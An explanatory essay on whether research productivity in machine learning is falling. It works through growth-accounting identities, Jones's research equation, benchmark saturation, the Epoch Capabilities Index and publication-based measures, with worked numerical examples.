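# Is research productivity in machine learning declining?

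## What it means for research productivity to fall

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a unit of research effort yields. Economists usually compute it by dividing the growth rate of a technology, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of maize, by the number of people working to improve it. In nearly every field where they have tried this, productivity has fallen over the decades, which they summarize as ideas getting harder to find. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, is an obvious place to look for the same pattern because both the rate of progress and the number of researchers have grown very fast there.

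Many researchers moved into AI. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked 3.7 million computer scientists through their publications and found that 54% of their 918,862 moves between areas of the subject ended in AI. AI's share of all computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Growth was faster at the leading companies, where total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Meanwhile, the methods these people worked on also improved several-fold a year.

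Much of the disagreement over whether each researcher now achieves less comes from the meaning of "less". The same pair of growth rates can show research productivity collapsing, rising, or holding up unusually well, depending on what is divided by what.

### A number for progress

The division requires a measure of progress, and in machine learning the usual one is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. If last year's methods needed 900 units of compute to reach a certain score on a translation test and this year's methods need 300, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

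*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates this with a curve of capability against training compute. An innovation such as a better way of filtering the training data shifts the whole curve to the left, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. The developer can then use less compute, or keep using 900 units and get a model that would have needed 2,700 units under the old methods. This is why people in the field speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

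As a real example, Cunningham and colleagues consider how much training a model needs to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the general rate at roughly a factor of 3 per year. Other estimates differ, some by a lot.

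### The accounting identity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gave the argument about declining productivity its standard form. They start from an identity:

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation holds by definition, because research productivity is whatever number makes the two sides equal. Any conclusion drawn from it therefore depends on the data and on the convention of measuring growth as a percentage per year.

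A well-known example of falling research productivity is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued steadily for half a century, but it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, and because that rate held steady while the number of researchers rose, research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

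Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing total spending on research and development by the wage of a scientist, as Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. They call the result the effective number of researchers. A laboratory that spends half its budget on equipment has twice as many effective researchers as actual ones. In machine learning, where computers take up a large part of the budget, the two counts can differ greatly.

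Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in every area they studied. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Increasing the years of life saved by medical research, or the sales and market value of individual firms, also took more and more effort. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Clancy reviewed later work, including replications on firms in China and Germany, and found few exceptions. Hardly anyone disputes this pattern, though people still disagree about what it means.

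### A worked example

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples and the number of researchers doubles every year, which are round numbers not far from the published ones. The example starts with 100 researchers and an efficiency of 1, and the headcount stays fixed within each year. The growth rate in the table is the natural logarithm of 3, a continuous rate, because continuous rates can be added and divided directly.

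| Year | Researchers | Efficiency, start to end | Growth rate | Growth per 100 researchers | Absolute gain per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 3 to 9 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 9 to 27 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 800 | 27 to 81 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 6.75 |

Research productivity, which the identity defines as growth per researcher, halves every year. Yet the number of points of efficiency that each researcher adds rises by half every year.

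Efficiency grows at the same rate in every row, so research productivity halves only because the number of researchers doubles. Whenever a technology improves at a constant rate, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as the workforce grows. Lu and colleagues cite the finding that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves about every thirteen years. In the example it halves thirteen times as fast, mostly because machine learning's workforce grows about thirteen times as fast. The comparison doesn't show that machine learning is using up its ideas thirteen times as fast as the rest of the economy.

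Suppose 100 researchers triple efficiency in one year. If research productivity stayed constant, 200 researchers would increase efficiency ninefold the next year, and 400 would increase it 81-fold the year after. After three years, efficiency would be 2,187 times its starting level, rather than the 27 times shown in the table. No technology with a fast-growing workforce improves like that for long, so research productivity measured this way will appear to decline in such a field almost regardless of what its researchers achieve.

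### The research equation

The identity gives the size of the fall and no reason for it. For reasons, economists turn to an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, the level of the technology, which here is algorithmic efficiency. I is research effort, which combines all the inputs to research into one quantity. The three Greek letters are constants to be estimated.

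θ (theta) sets the general pace. Double it, and growth doubles at every level of technology and effort. It also absorbs the choice of units, such as whether one counts researchers singly or in thousands. It matters least of the three, because, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out, it changes the speed of long-run growth but never its kind.

λ (lambda) measures how much simultaneous effort adds. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. At λ = 0.5 they produce only 41% more, since people working at the same time try the same things, wait for the same machines and publish the same result in the same month. Economists call this duplication, or stepping on toes. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found that it is fairly strong in most data.

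β (beta) measures how fast growth becomes harder to get as the technology advances. At β = 0 a given team produces the same percentage growth at any level of A. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth that the team can produce, and at β = 3 doubling A cuts that growth to an eighth. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier.

β is the parameter that people have in mind when they say that ideas are getting harder to find, and it is easy to read too much into it. It records that growth per unit of effort falls as A rises. The cause might be nature, if researchers pick the easy discoveries first. It might equally be the institutions. Clancy lists several suspects of this second kind, among them an ageing scientific workforce, the retreat of companies from basic science and the growing weight of citation counts. Lu and colleagues would add another, a crowd that converges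 on the winning method and so thins out the variety from which the next method would have come. All of these would produce a positive β, and only the first would be a fact about ideas.

What matters most for the long run is the ratio r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research effort. Its meaning comes out in two steps. Suppose that A grows at a steady rate. Then the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the drag from A^(−β) must exactly cancel the push from I^λ. Written in growth rates, β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of I. Rearranged:

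r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

Under steady growth, we can calculate r from the trends in efficiency and the number of researchers alone. In the example, r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58, so efficiency doubles 1.58 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), then β = 1/1.58 ≈ 0.63.

The two trends fix only the ratio of λ to β. With λ = 0.5, the same data give β ≈ 0.32, half the value for λ = 1. Estimating how quickly ideas are getting harder to find therefore requires first assuming how much researchers get in each other's way. The trends also fit a degenerate solution in which λ and β are both zero and efficiency triples every year regardless of research effort. Erdil and colleagues report that, in practice, models using measures of research input often fail to outperform this one statistically.

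Moore's Law is the best-known example of a sharp fall in research productivity, yet its returns to research, as measured by r, were high. Chip density grew about 35% a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, and a β of about 0.2 if λ = 1. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

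### Three questions in one

"Is research productivity declining?" can thus stand for at least three different questions, and the example answers them differently.

In the example, proportional progress per researcher falls by half every year. This follows almost directly from the growth of the workforce and has little to do with how hard the remaining problems are.

The question may instead be whether β is above zero, meaning that the same team would find it harder to raise efficiency by, say, 10% from a high level than from a low one. Progress per researcher can fall even when β is zero. If β = 0 and λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises growth by 41%, so growth per researcher drops by 29%. That drop comes entirely from crowding, since ideas have not become harder to find. Distinguishing crowding from a positive β requires a period in which effort and efficiency did not both rise smoothly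 together, and machine learning has had few of those.

The remaining question is whether r is above or below 1. In the example it is 1.58, which looks healthy. Nothing dramatic happens at 1 when humans do the research, but the threshold matters especially for the prospect of AI systems that do the research themselves. In the simplest models, their progress speeds up if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below.

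Holding research effort constant shows how much depends on β. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at the same continuous rate as before, ln 3 a year. The research equation then has the exact solution A(t) = (1 + β t ln 3)^(1/β), which approaches tripling every year as β approaches 0.

| Efficiency with constant effort | β = 0 | β = 0.63 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
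| After 5 years | 243 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| After 10 years | 59,049 | 26.6 | 3.2 |
| Growth rate by then | 200% a year | 15% a year | 3% a year |

With β = 0, a fixed group of researchers triples efficiency every year indefinitely. Paul Romer's growth models, the earliest to include research, make this assumption, and under the accounting identity anything less counts as a decline in research productivity. With β = 0.63, the same group still improves efficiency by a factor of nearly 27 in ten years, but its growth rate falls to 15% a year by the end. With β = 3, it makes about half of its ten-year gain by the end of the second year, and progress is then close to a standstill. Ideas are getting harder to find in both of the last two columns, but progress slows far more with β = 3.

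In the table, the fixed group's absolute gains can grow even while its growth rate falls. At β = 0.63, it adds 1.3 points of efficiency in its first year and 3.6 in its tenth. At β = 3, its yearly gains also shrink, from 0.6 points to 0.1. The dividing line is β = 1, where constant effort adds the same amount every year.

### Proportional or absolute gains

Economists have long argued about that border. Clancy illustrates the argument with maize. Between 1980 and 2008, American research effort in agriculture stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 to around 150. Yet the growth rate fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, because the same 1.5 bushels is a smaller fraction of a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues would count this as declining research productivity. Their critics reply that the researchers are doing exactly as well as they ever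 did. In the notation of the research equation, maize is a case of β = 1, and the disagreement is over whether "no decline" should mean β = 0 or β = 1. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions the proportional standard: "But why should that be the benchmark?"

Growth theory measures technological progress in percentage terms because income per head has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time, and the models that explain this need technology to do the same. That is a good reason for economists to use percentages when explaining national income, but a weaker one for someone who only wants to know whether researchers are getting worse at their job.

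In machine learning there is a second, stronger reason: absolute gains depend on whether one measures efficiency or its inverse, the compute needed for a fixed task. In the example, efficiency rises from 1 to 3 to 9, and the absolute gain per researcher grows by half each year. Over the same period, a task that initially needs 900 units of compute needs 300 after one year, 100 after two and 33 after three. The savings are 600, 200 and 67 units. Divided among 100, 200 and 400 researchers, that is 600 units per hundred researchers in the first year, 100 in the second and 17 in the third, a fall of five-sixths each year. The proportional rate of improvement is ln 3 a year by either measure.

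The proportional standard is still not neutral, because it requires deciding which quantity counts as the technology. Erdil and colleagues note that for a given series X, it may be unclear whether to use X, its logarithm or its exponential. For example, a test score that rises by the same number of points each year shows shrinking percentage growth. But if each extra point takes a constant multiple of effective compute, the same progress measured as efficiency shows constant percentage growth. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is to pick the version that eventually grows exponentially when effort grows exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency, which improves by repeated multiplication, fits this rule well enough, but the level of a benchmark score usually does not.

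Another objection is that inventors may be finding as many ideas as before, even if less of the benefit reaches the economy. The essay in Asterisk draws on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked American census records of firms to patent filings. They found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The increase is too noisy to be certain of, but the ratio clearly did not fall. Breakthrough patents, those that later patents build on, roughly tripled per dollar. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the payoff to research in manufacturing productivity rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, and infers that research results also went out of date faster. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may patent more for legal reasons. Still, the distinction between finding ideas and benefiting from them also applies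 to machine learning. Algorithmic efficiency improves only once somebody uses an idea in training and it saves compute, so a good method that nobody adopts adds to measured research effort but not to measured output.

### The economy as a yardstick

People usually judge whether an estimate of r for machine learning is high or low by comparing it with the figure for the whole American economy. Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 0.32, and that its own replication gave a median of 0.25. With λ = 1, an r of 0.32 corresponds to a β of about 3.1, which is why the last column of the table above uses 3.

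This figure is appealing partly because it covers every industry and goes back to the 1930s, whereas most studies of a single technology cover one product over a few decades. Forecasts of long-run economic growth also depend on it. Because it is low, it serves as the pessimistic end of the range.

If efficiency in machine learning responded to research effort as the productivity of the whole economy does, with an r of 0.32 rather than 1.58, doubling the number of researchers every year would in the long run support efficiency growth of only about 25% a year. To keep efficiency tripling every year, laboratories would have to multiply their effort about 31-fold each year. Effort has not grown nearly that fast, so either the returns in machine learning are well above the economy's or the field is in an unusual early period that will not last. We cannot determine which from the two growth rates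 alone, because the formula for r assumes that growth is already steady.

Economists measure the technology of a whole economy by total factor productivity, the output it gets from given amounts of labour and capital. This can change for reasons that have little to do with invention, so the comparison also needs some care. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less often. A low r for the economy may partly reflect these changes.

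The value of r also depends on the unit used to measure progress, so the same r can mean different things in different fields. If one measured chips by the width of a transistor instead of by how many transistors fit on a given area, the growth rate would halve, since density is proportional to the inverse square of the width. This would lower r from about 5 to about 2.6, even though the chips and the people who design them would be the same. Comparing r for algorithmic efficiency with r for national productivity involves the same kind of choice of units, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two.

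## Benchmark records, papers and citations as measures of output

Tamay Besiroglu made the first direct test of research productivity in machine learning in his 2020 master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He measured progress by record scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as photographs for a program to label. Researchers publish their scores so that others can see whether a new method beats the old ones. Besiroglu gathered the record scores on 93 benchmarks, most of them in computer vision and language, and compared the growth in those scores with the growth of the research behind them.

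He measured that research by counting the unique authors who published on each area in Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and on the preprint server arXiv, according to Clancy's essay *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* in What's New Under the Sun. In computer vision, for which he had 56 measures of progress, the count rose about tenfold while the records improved no faster than before. Language processing and machine learning on graphs (data arranged as networks) showed the same pattern. If ten times as many people make progress at the old pace, each of them produces a tenth as much on average.

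### Crowding and help from earlier work

Besiroglu wanted to know where the decline came from, so he estimated a production function, an equation that relates the inputs of research to its results. It contains the two forces in Jones's research equation. One is duplication, which λ measures. The other is the effect of earlier work on later work, which economists call standing on shoulders. It is easiest to see after multiplying both sides of the research equation by A, which turns percentage growth into absolute growth:

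dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ

If β is below 1, the exponent on A is positive, and each advance makes the next one larger in absolute terms.

Besiroglu found strong duplication, so output grew much less than in proportion to the number of researchers. He also found that earlier work made later work easier, which offset part of the loss. On balance, productivity still fell by between 4% and 26% a year.

When researchers duplicate much of each other's work, such a decline doesn't necessarily mean that good ideas are running out, because crowding lowers progress per researcher even when β is zero. Recruiting more slowly could slow the decline in a crowded field, but it wouldn't help a field whose good ideas are running out.

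Research productivity halves in 17 years if it falls 4% a year, the low end of the range, and in a little over two years if it falls 26% a year, the high end. For the American economy as a whole, it halves in 13 years. The estimate is therefore consistent with the general finding that research productivity falls, but it does not show whether machine learning is an ordinary case or an extreme one.

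The data also have weaknesses that a different equation cannot fix. They include only published records, and the best of many attempts is partly luck. On a test of 10,000 photographs, a method with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score within about 0.3 points of 90%. If luck affected each method independently, the best of ten equally good methods would score about 0.5 points too high on average, and the best of a thousand about 1 point too high. The effect is smaller in practice because all the methods are tested on the same photographs, so their luck is partly shared. Still, a larger field will set higher records without better methods, which makes productivity look higher than it is.

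In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 surveys from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other areas, and concluded that advances "often evaporate under closer scrutiny" or apply less widely than their inventors hoped.

Besiroglu's equation also had no term for compute. Developers broke many records in those years partly by training larger models for longer, so attributing all of the improvement to researchers overstates their contribution. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If the contribution of compute grew over the period, the contribution of researchers themselves could have declined faster than 26% a year, the fast end of the estimates.

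Finally, his data end in 2020, before chatbots and most of the growth in company laboratories. Updating his estimate with the same method would require benchmarks on which scores can still improve, and these are now scarce.

### Why bounded scores mislead

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and this limit alone can make productivity appear to fall. The table shows a hypothetical team of constant size that halves its program's error rate every year.

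| Year | Accuracy | Growth in accuracy | Change in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | | | |
| 1 | 90% | 12.5% | halved | 0.81 |
| 2 | 95% | 5.6% | halved | 0.75 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.6% | halved | 0.72 |

Measured by growth in accuracy, the team's productivity fell by nearly four-fifths between the first year and the third. Measured by errors, the team did equally well every year. Measured by log-odds, its productivity fell by about a tenth. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, a common way of stretching a scale near its ends.

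This is why Besiroglu corrected for scores near the ceiling. Such a correction has to assume where the ceiling is, though, and the ceiling may be below 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can make performance level off before it reaches a perfect score. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a program that makes no mistakes will score 98%. Moving from 95% to 97.5% then looks like a halving of errors, from 5 points to 2.5, although the program's own mistakes have fallen from 3 points to 0.5, a factor of six.

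Similarly, at the lower end of the scale, a weak model and a very weak one both score zero on a hard test, or about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. A typical benchmark therefore shows little progress at first, then a rapid climb, then little progress again. Research productivity appears to rise if measured over the first two phases and to collapse if measured over the last two.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest observed. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap that chance alone would produce. The index is near 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable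 and near 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 and above count as high, and 0.9 and above as very high.

If the best model scores 90% on a test of 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, Akhtar and colleagues treat the test as though it had only 50 questions, the square root of the actual number. They do this so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate their results. With 50 questions, chance would produce a gap of about 6 points between two equal models. R, the observed gap divided by the chance gap, is then 0.32, and the saturation index is 0.90, which is very high. With all 2,500 questions counted, chance would produce a gap of less than 1 point and the index would drop to 0.006, which is very low.

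The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on that choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full size instead, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. Most of the others moved just one step, and the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the count. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test questions tended to be less saturated, while keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference.

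A benchmark can also be saturated without models having mastered it. The index can be high when all the leading models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new kind of model may end the stagnation. Faulty tests can hold scores down too. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

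These problems affect tests like Besiroglu's. The record on a saturated benchmark barely changes in a year, however much good research is done, so the data will show research productivity falling regardless. Dropping saturated benchmarks creates a different bias, because progress is currently fast on the ones that remain.

### An index that keeps taking in new tests

Another response is to let the set of benchmarks grow. Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index, similar to a stock market index. It rises when somebody improves a score or introduces a new benchmark, so it has no ceiling even though each benchmark does.

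They then compared it, along with papers, patents and chess ratings, with a standard production function from economics:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing equipment measured by its speed, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A is productivity, which covers whatever the two inputs don't explain. (In the research equation, A is the level of the technology instead.) The exponent α measures how much output depends on computers. Rather than fitting α to their output data, Douglas and Verstyuk inferred it from American industry accounts, in which research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, leaving an α of about 0.2. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so with α at 0.2 it would by itself double output about every ten years.

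Papers and patents doubled every ten years, while the combined index and the chess ratings doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Over the last decade, papers and patents fell below the level that the model predicts from computers and people, and the benchmark measures rose above it. For the same inputs, productivity therefore fell or rose depending on which output is measured.

Douglas and Verstyuk give a reason to doubt the rise. They assumed that AI research takes a constant share of all computing, yet sales by NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's computing grew faster than they assumed, their model would fit the benchmark index better and the number of papers worse, and some of the apparent gain in productivity would be due to more computing. They also warn that a few decades of annual figures, each closely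 tied to the one before, is a small sample.

Their standard is also less demanding than Besiroglu's. A constant A in this equation means constant output for a given set of inputs. For papers, that is a steady number a year, which is not exponential progress, and the proportional standard of Bloom and colleagues would count it as a decline.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives every model a single score, regardless of which benchmarks it was tested on. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams.

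The method assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and each benchmark one level of difficulty, D. A benchmark also has a slope, α, which says how sharply its scores react when capability changes. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. A model well above that level should score close to 100%, and one well below it close to zero. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

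Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 points. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal ability better, but only within a narrow range around its difficulty. Using overlapping benchmarks widens that range. Results from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the method can compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

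The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses a Bayesian version of the same idea, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as an average. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range carry little information. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any steady trend over time cannot come from an assumption built into the method.

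The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions would be the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by 50, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The best score on this scale has risen at a nearly steady rate, apart from one acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, and warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, Epoch AI measured progress since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June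 2026.

An estimate of research productivity that ended in 2020, or even in early 2024, would have missed that acceleration. Progress per researcher still fell, because the yearly gain less than doubled while staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three every year between 2022 and 2025.

A single score can hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the method predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, which they take as weak evidence that developers aim for different skills. They also think the method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index will overrate a model that developers have tuned to do well on popular tests. To reduce the bias from developers publishing only flattering scores, it runs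 some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards.

Early scores also have wide margins of error. GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. That interval is wider than a year's progress at the old pace, so any estimate of how productivity changed around then depends on a starting point that could be off by several points.

### The index or its exponential

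The research equation requires a growth rate, which the ECI does not provide because percentage changes in the index depend on where the scale puts zero. A rise from 150 to 164 is 9% on the published scale. Ho and colleagues' original scale put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early language benchmark. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, a gap of 0.84 that corresponds to 20 points on the ECI. The same 14-point rise is therefore a gain of about 0.59, or 22%, on the original scale.

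One can avoid this by treating the ECI as a logarithm and taking its exponential as the level of technology. Equal steps on the index then become equal percentage gains. The table shows research productivity, with the first year set to 100, when research effort is fixed and the ECI rises by 14 points every year.

| Year | ECI, start to end | Technology is the ECI | Technology is the original score | Technology is the exponential of the ECI |
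|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 to 164 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 164 to 178 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| 3 | 178 to 192 | 85 | 71 | 100 |
| 10 | 276 to 290 | 55 | 36 | 100 |

If research effort is constant, productivity is stable in the last column and falls in the two before it, at rates that depend on where zero is on the scale. But research effort has not been constant. If it doubles every year, the third-year values become 21, 18 and 25. Productivity then falls steeply in all three columns, because the doubling of effort has a larger effect than the choice of scale.

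The choice still matters for the long-run parameters. Let C be the ECI, c its fixed yearly gain, and let effort I grow exponentially. With C as the technology, the research equation reads

c/C = θ C^(−β) I^λ, and therefore C^(β−1) = (θ/c) I^λ

The left side is a power of a quantity that grows linearly, while the right side grows exponentially. No power of a linearly growing quantity grows as fast as an exponential, so the two sides can only be equal if λ = 0 and β = 1, meaning that effort has no influence. A fit to real data would not return exactly these values, but the estimates would move towards them as the series grew longer.

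With A = e^(kC) as the technology, its growth rate is kc, a constant. The two sides then balance when β times kc equals λ times the growth rate of effort, which gives

r = λ/β = kc ÷ growth rate of effort

This is well behaved, but it depends on k, the number of e-folds of improvement (multiplications by about 2.72) that one unit of the index represents, and the benchmark scores cannot determine k. Ho and colleagues measured frontier progress of 0.55 units a year on the original scale. If k is 1 and effort doubles every year, r is 0.55/0.69, or about 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1 that matters for self-sustaining progress by AI researchers.

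Ho and colleagues also related their scores to the time horizon, a measure with a natural unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time people need for the longest tasks the model completes at a given success rate. The horizon rises with capability as e^(3.69 C − 4.58). Ho and colleagues fitted this formula on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With k at 3.69, progress of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, and r is about 2.9. The scores, the researchers and the doubling of effort are the same as with k at 1, but r is now far above the threshold.

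Epoch AI gives a similar rule for the published ECI, on which about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at launch. In its analysis of acceleration, Epoch AI accordingly took the logarithm of the time horizon to get a roughly straight line, but used the ECI without transforming it.

This makes the exponential the natural choice for the research equation, and Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb supports the same choice, but it does not make the time horizon the right measure of technology. Someone who cares about the cost of training would choose k so that A tracks algorithmic efficiency, and would get a different r.

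Maize yields illustrate the objection that progress may simply be linear and that economists are wrong to expect anything else. Clancy replies that growth models already allow for this. They assume that the same real resources yield the same number of new ideas, and they count equipment, which improves as the economy does, among those resources. A fixed number of researchers with steadily better tools should therefore be able to sustain a constant percentage rate of progress.

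In machine learning the tools are mostly computers, which have improved very fast. A team of fixed size that adds 14 points a year with ever more compute is less productive per unit of real resources than one that makes the same gain with unchanged machines.

### Papers, citations and the burden of knowledge

Publications are a possible alternative to benchmarks because they exist for every area and go back decades. However, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), the literature contains at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and they do not move together. Papers per researcher have risen sharply, while measures of breakthroughs and of disruption, the degree to which a paper displaces earlier work, have been flat.

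In a paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a reason why scientists may find progress harder even as they publish more. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) summarizes his argument that the cause is the success of science. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. People respond by training longer, specializing, and working in larger teams that together know what one person used to know. In the research equation, a growing burden would show up as a positive β.

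In 2024, Charlie Harrison looked for signs of it in AI. He searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and found about 328,000 publications in AI and neighbouring subjects. He narrowed these to 12 long-running journals and conferences, to keep publication standards as consistent as possible, and added prominent papers from arXiv. That left 5,186 papers from the 12 venues and 1,422 from arXiv, dated 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of co-authors and references both rose, faster on arXiv than in the 12 venues. Studies of leading journals in mathematics and economics had found similar trends.

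Harrison took this as good evidence that the burden of knowledge is growing in AI, but his measures are indirect. The numbers of co-authors and references don't measure what research produces, and both can rise for reasons unrelated to difficulty. He did not test two other predictions of the theory, that people will make their first contribution at a later age and in a narrower speciality. Unlike the studies of mathematics and economics, his did not isolate authors' first publications, so the growing share of senior researchers, who may collaborate and cite more, could explain part of the trend. He estimated about an 80% chance that the pattern would hold if he looked only at first publications.

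Changing norms are a serious alternative explanation for larger teams and longer reference lists. Suppose 100 researchers work in pairs and each puts their name to two papers a year, for a total of 100 papers. If supervisors and employers start to expect longer publication lists, the same people might work in fours, with each name on four papers. They would still produce 100 papers in the same hours, but the average team would have doubled in size without anyone needing to know more. Reference lists may likewise grow because reviewers expect more thorough ones, or because search engines make related work easier to find.

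Longer reference lists also distort citation counts, the usual measure of a paper's importance. If the number of papers published each year doubles and each cites twice as many earlier works, the total number of citations quadruples. The average older paper then looks more influential than its predecessors did, even if it is no better. Longer lists lower disruption scores, however. A common version of the score credits a paper when later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. As reference lists lengthen, later papers will more often cite both, so the score falls even if new ideas displace old ones as often as before.

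Duplicated work also makes a simple count of papers unreliable. *Position* (2024), an argument for publishing negative results in machine learning, describes a field so crowded that people in the same speciality study the same problems, invent similar methods and reach similar conclusions. Several groups may each publish a version of a method that works, which adds several papers to the count for one idea. Groups usually don't publish methods that fail, so others use time and compute trying them again. The number of papers per idea could therefore rise while each idea takes more effort.

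Generative AI has since made papers easier to write. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* draws on an argument by Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), who describe a "production-progress gap" in which publications have grown by orders of magnitude over a century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened. They expect AI to widen the gap, because it speeds up production without removing whatever holds back progress. AI also creates a feedback loop, in which models trained on existing papers reproduce their conventions, researchers publish papers written with the models' help, and those papers become training material for the next models. Research productivity measured in papers will therefore rise, whether or not the methods improve.

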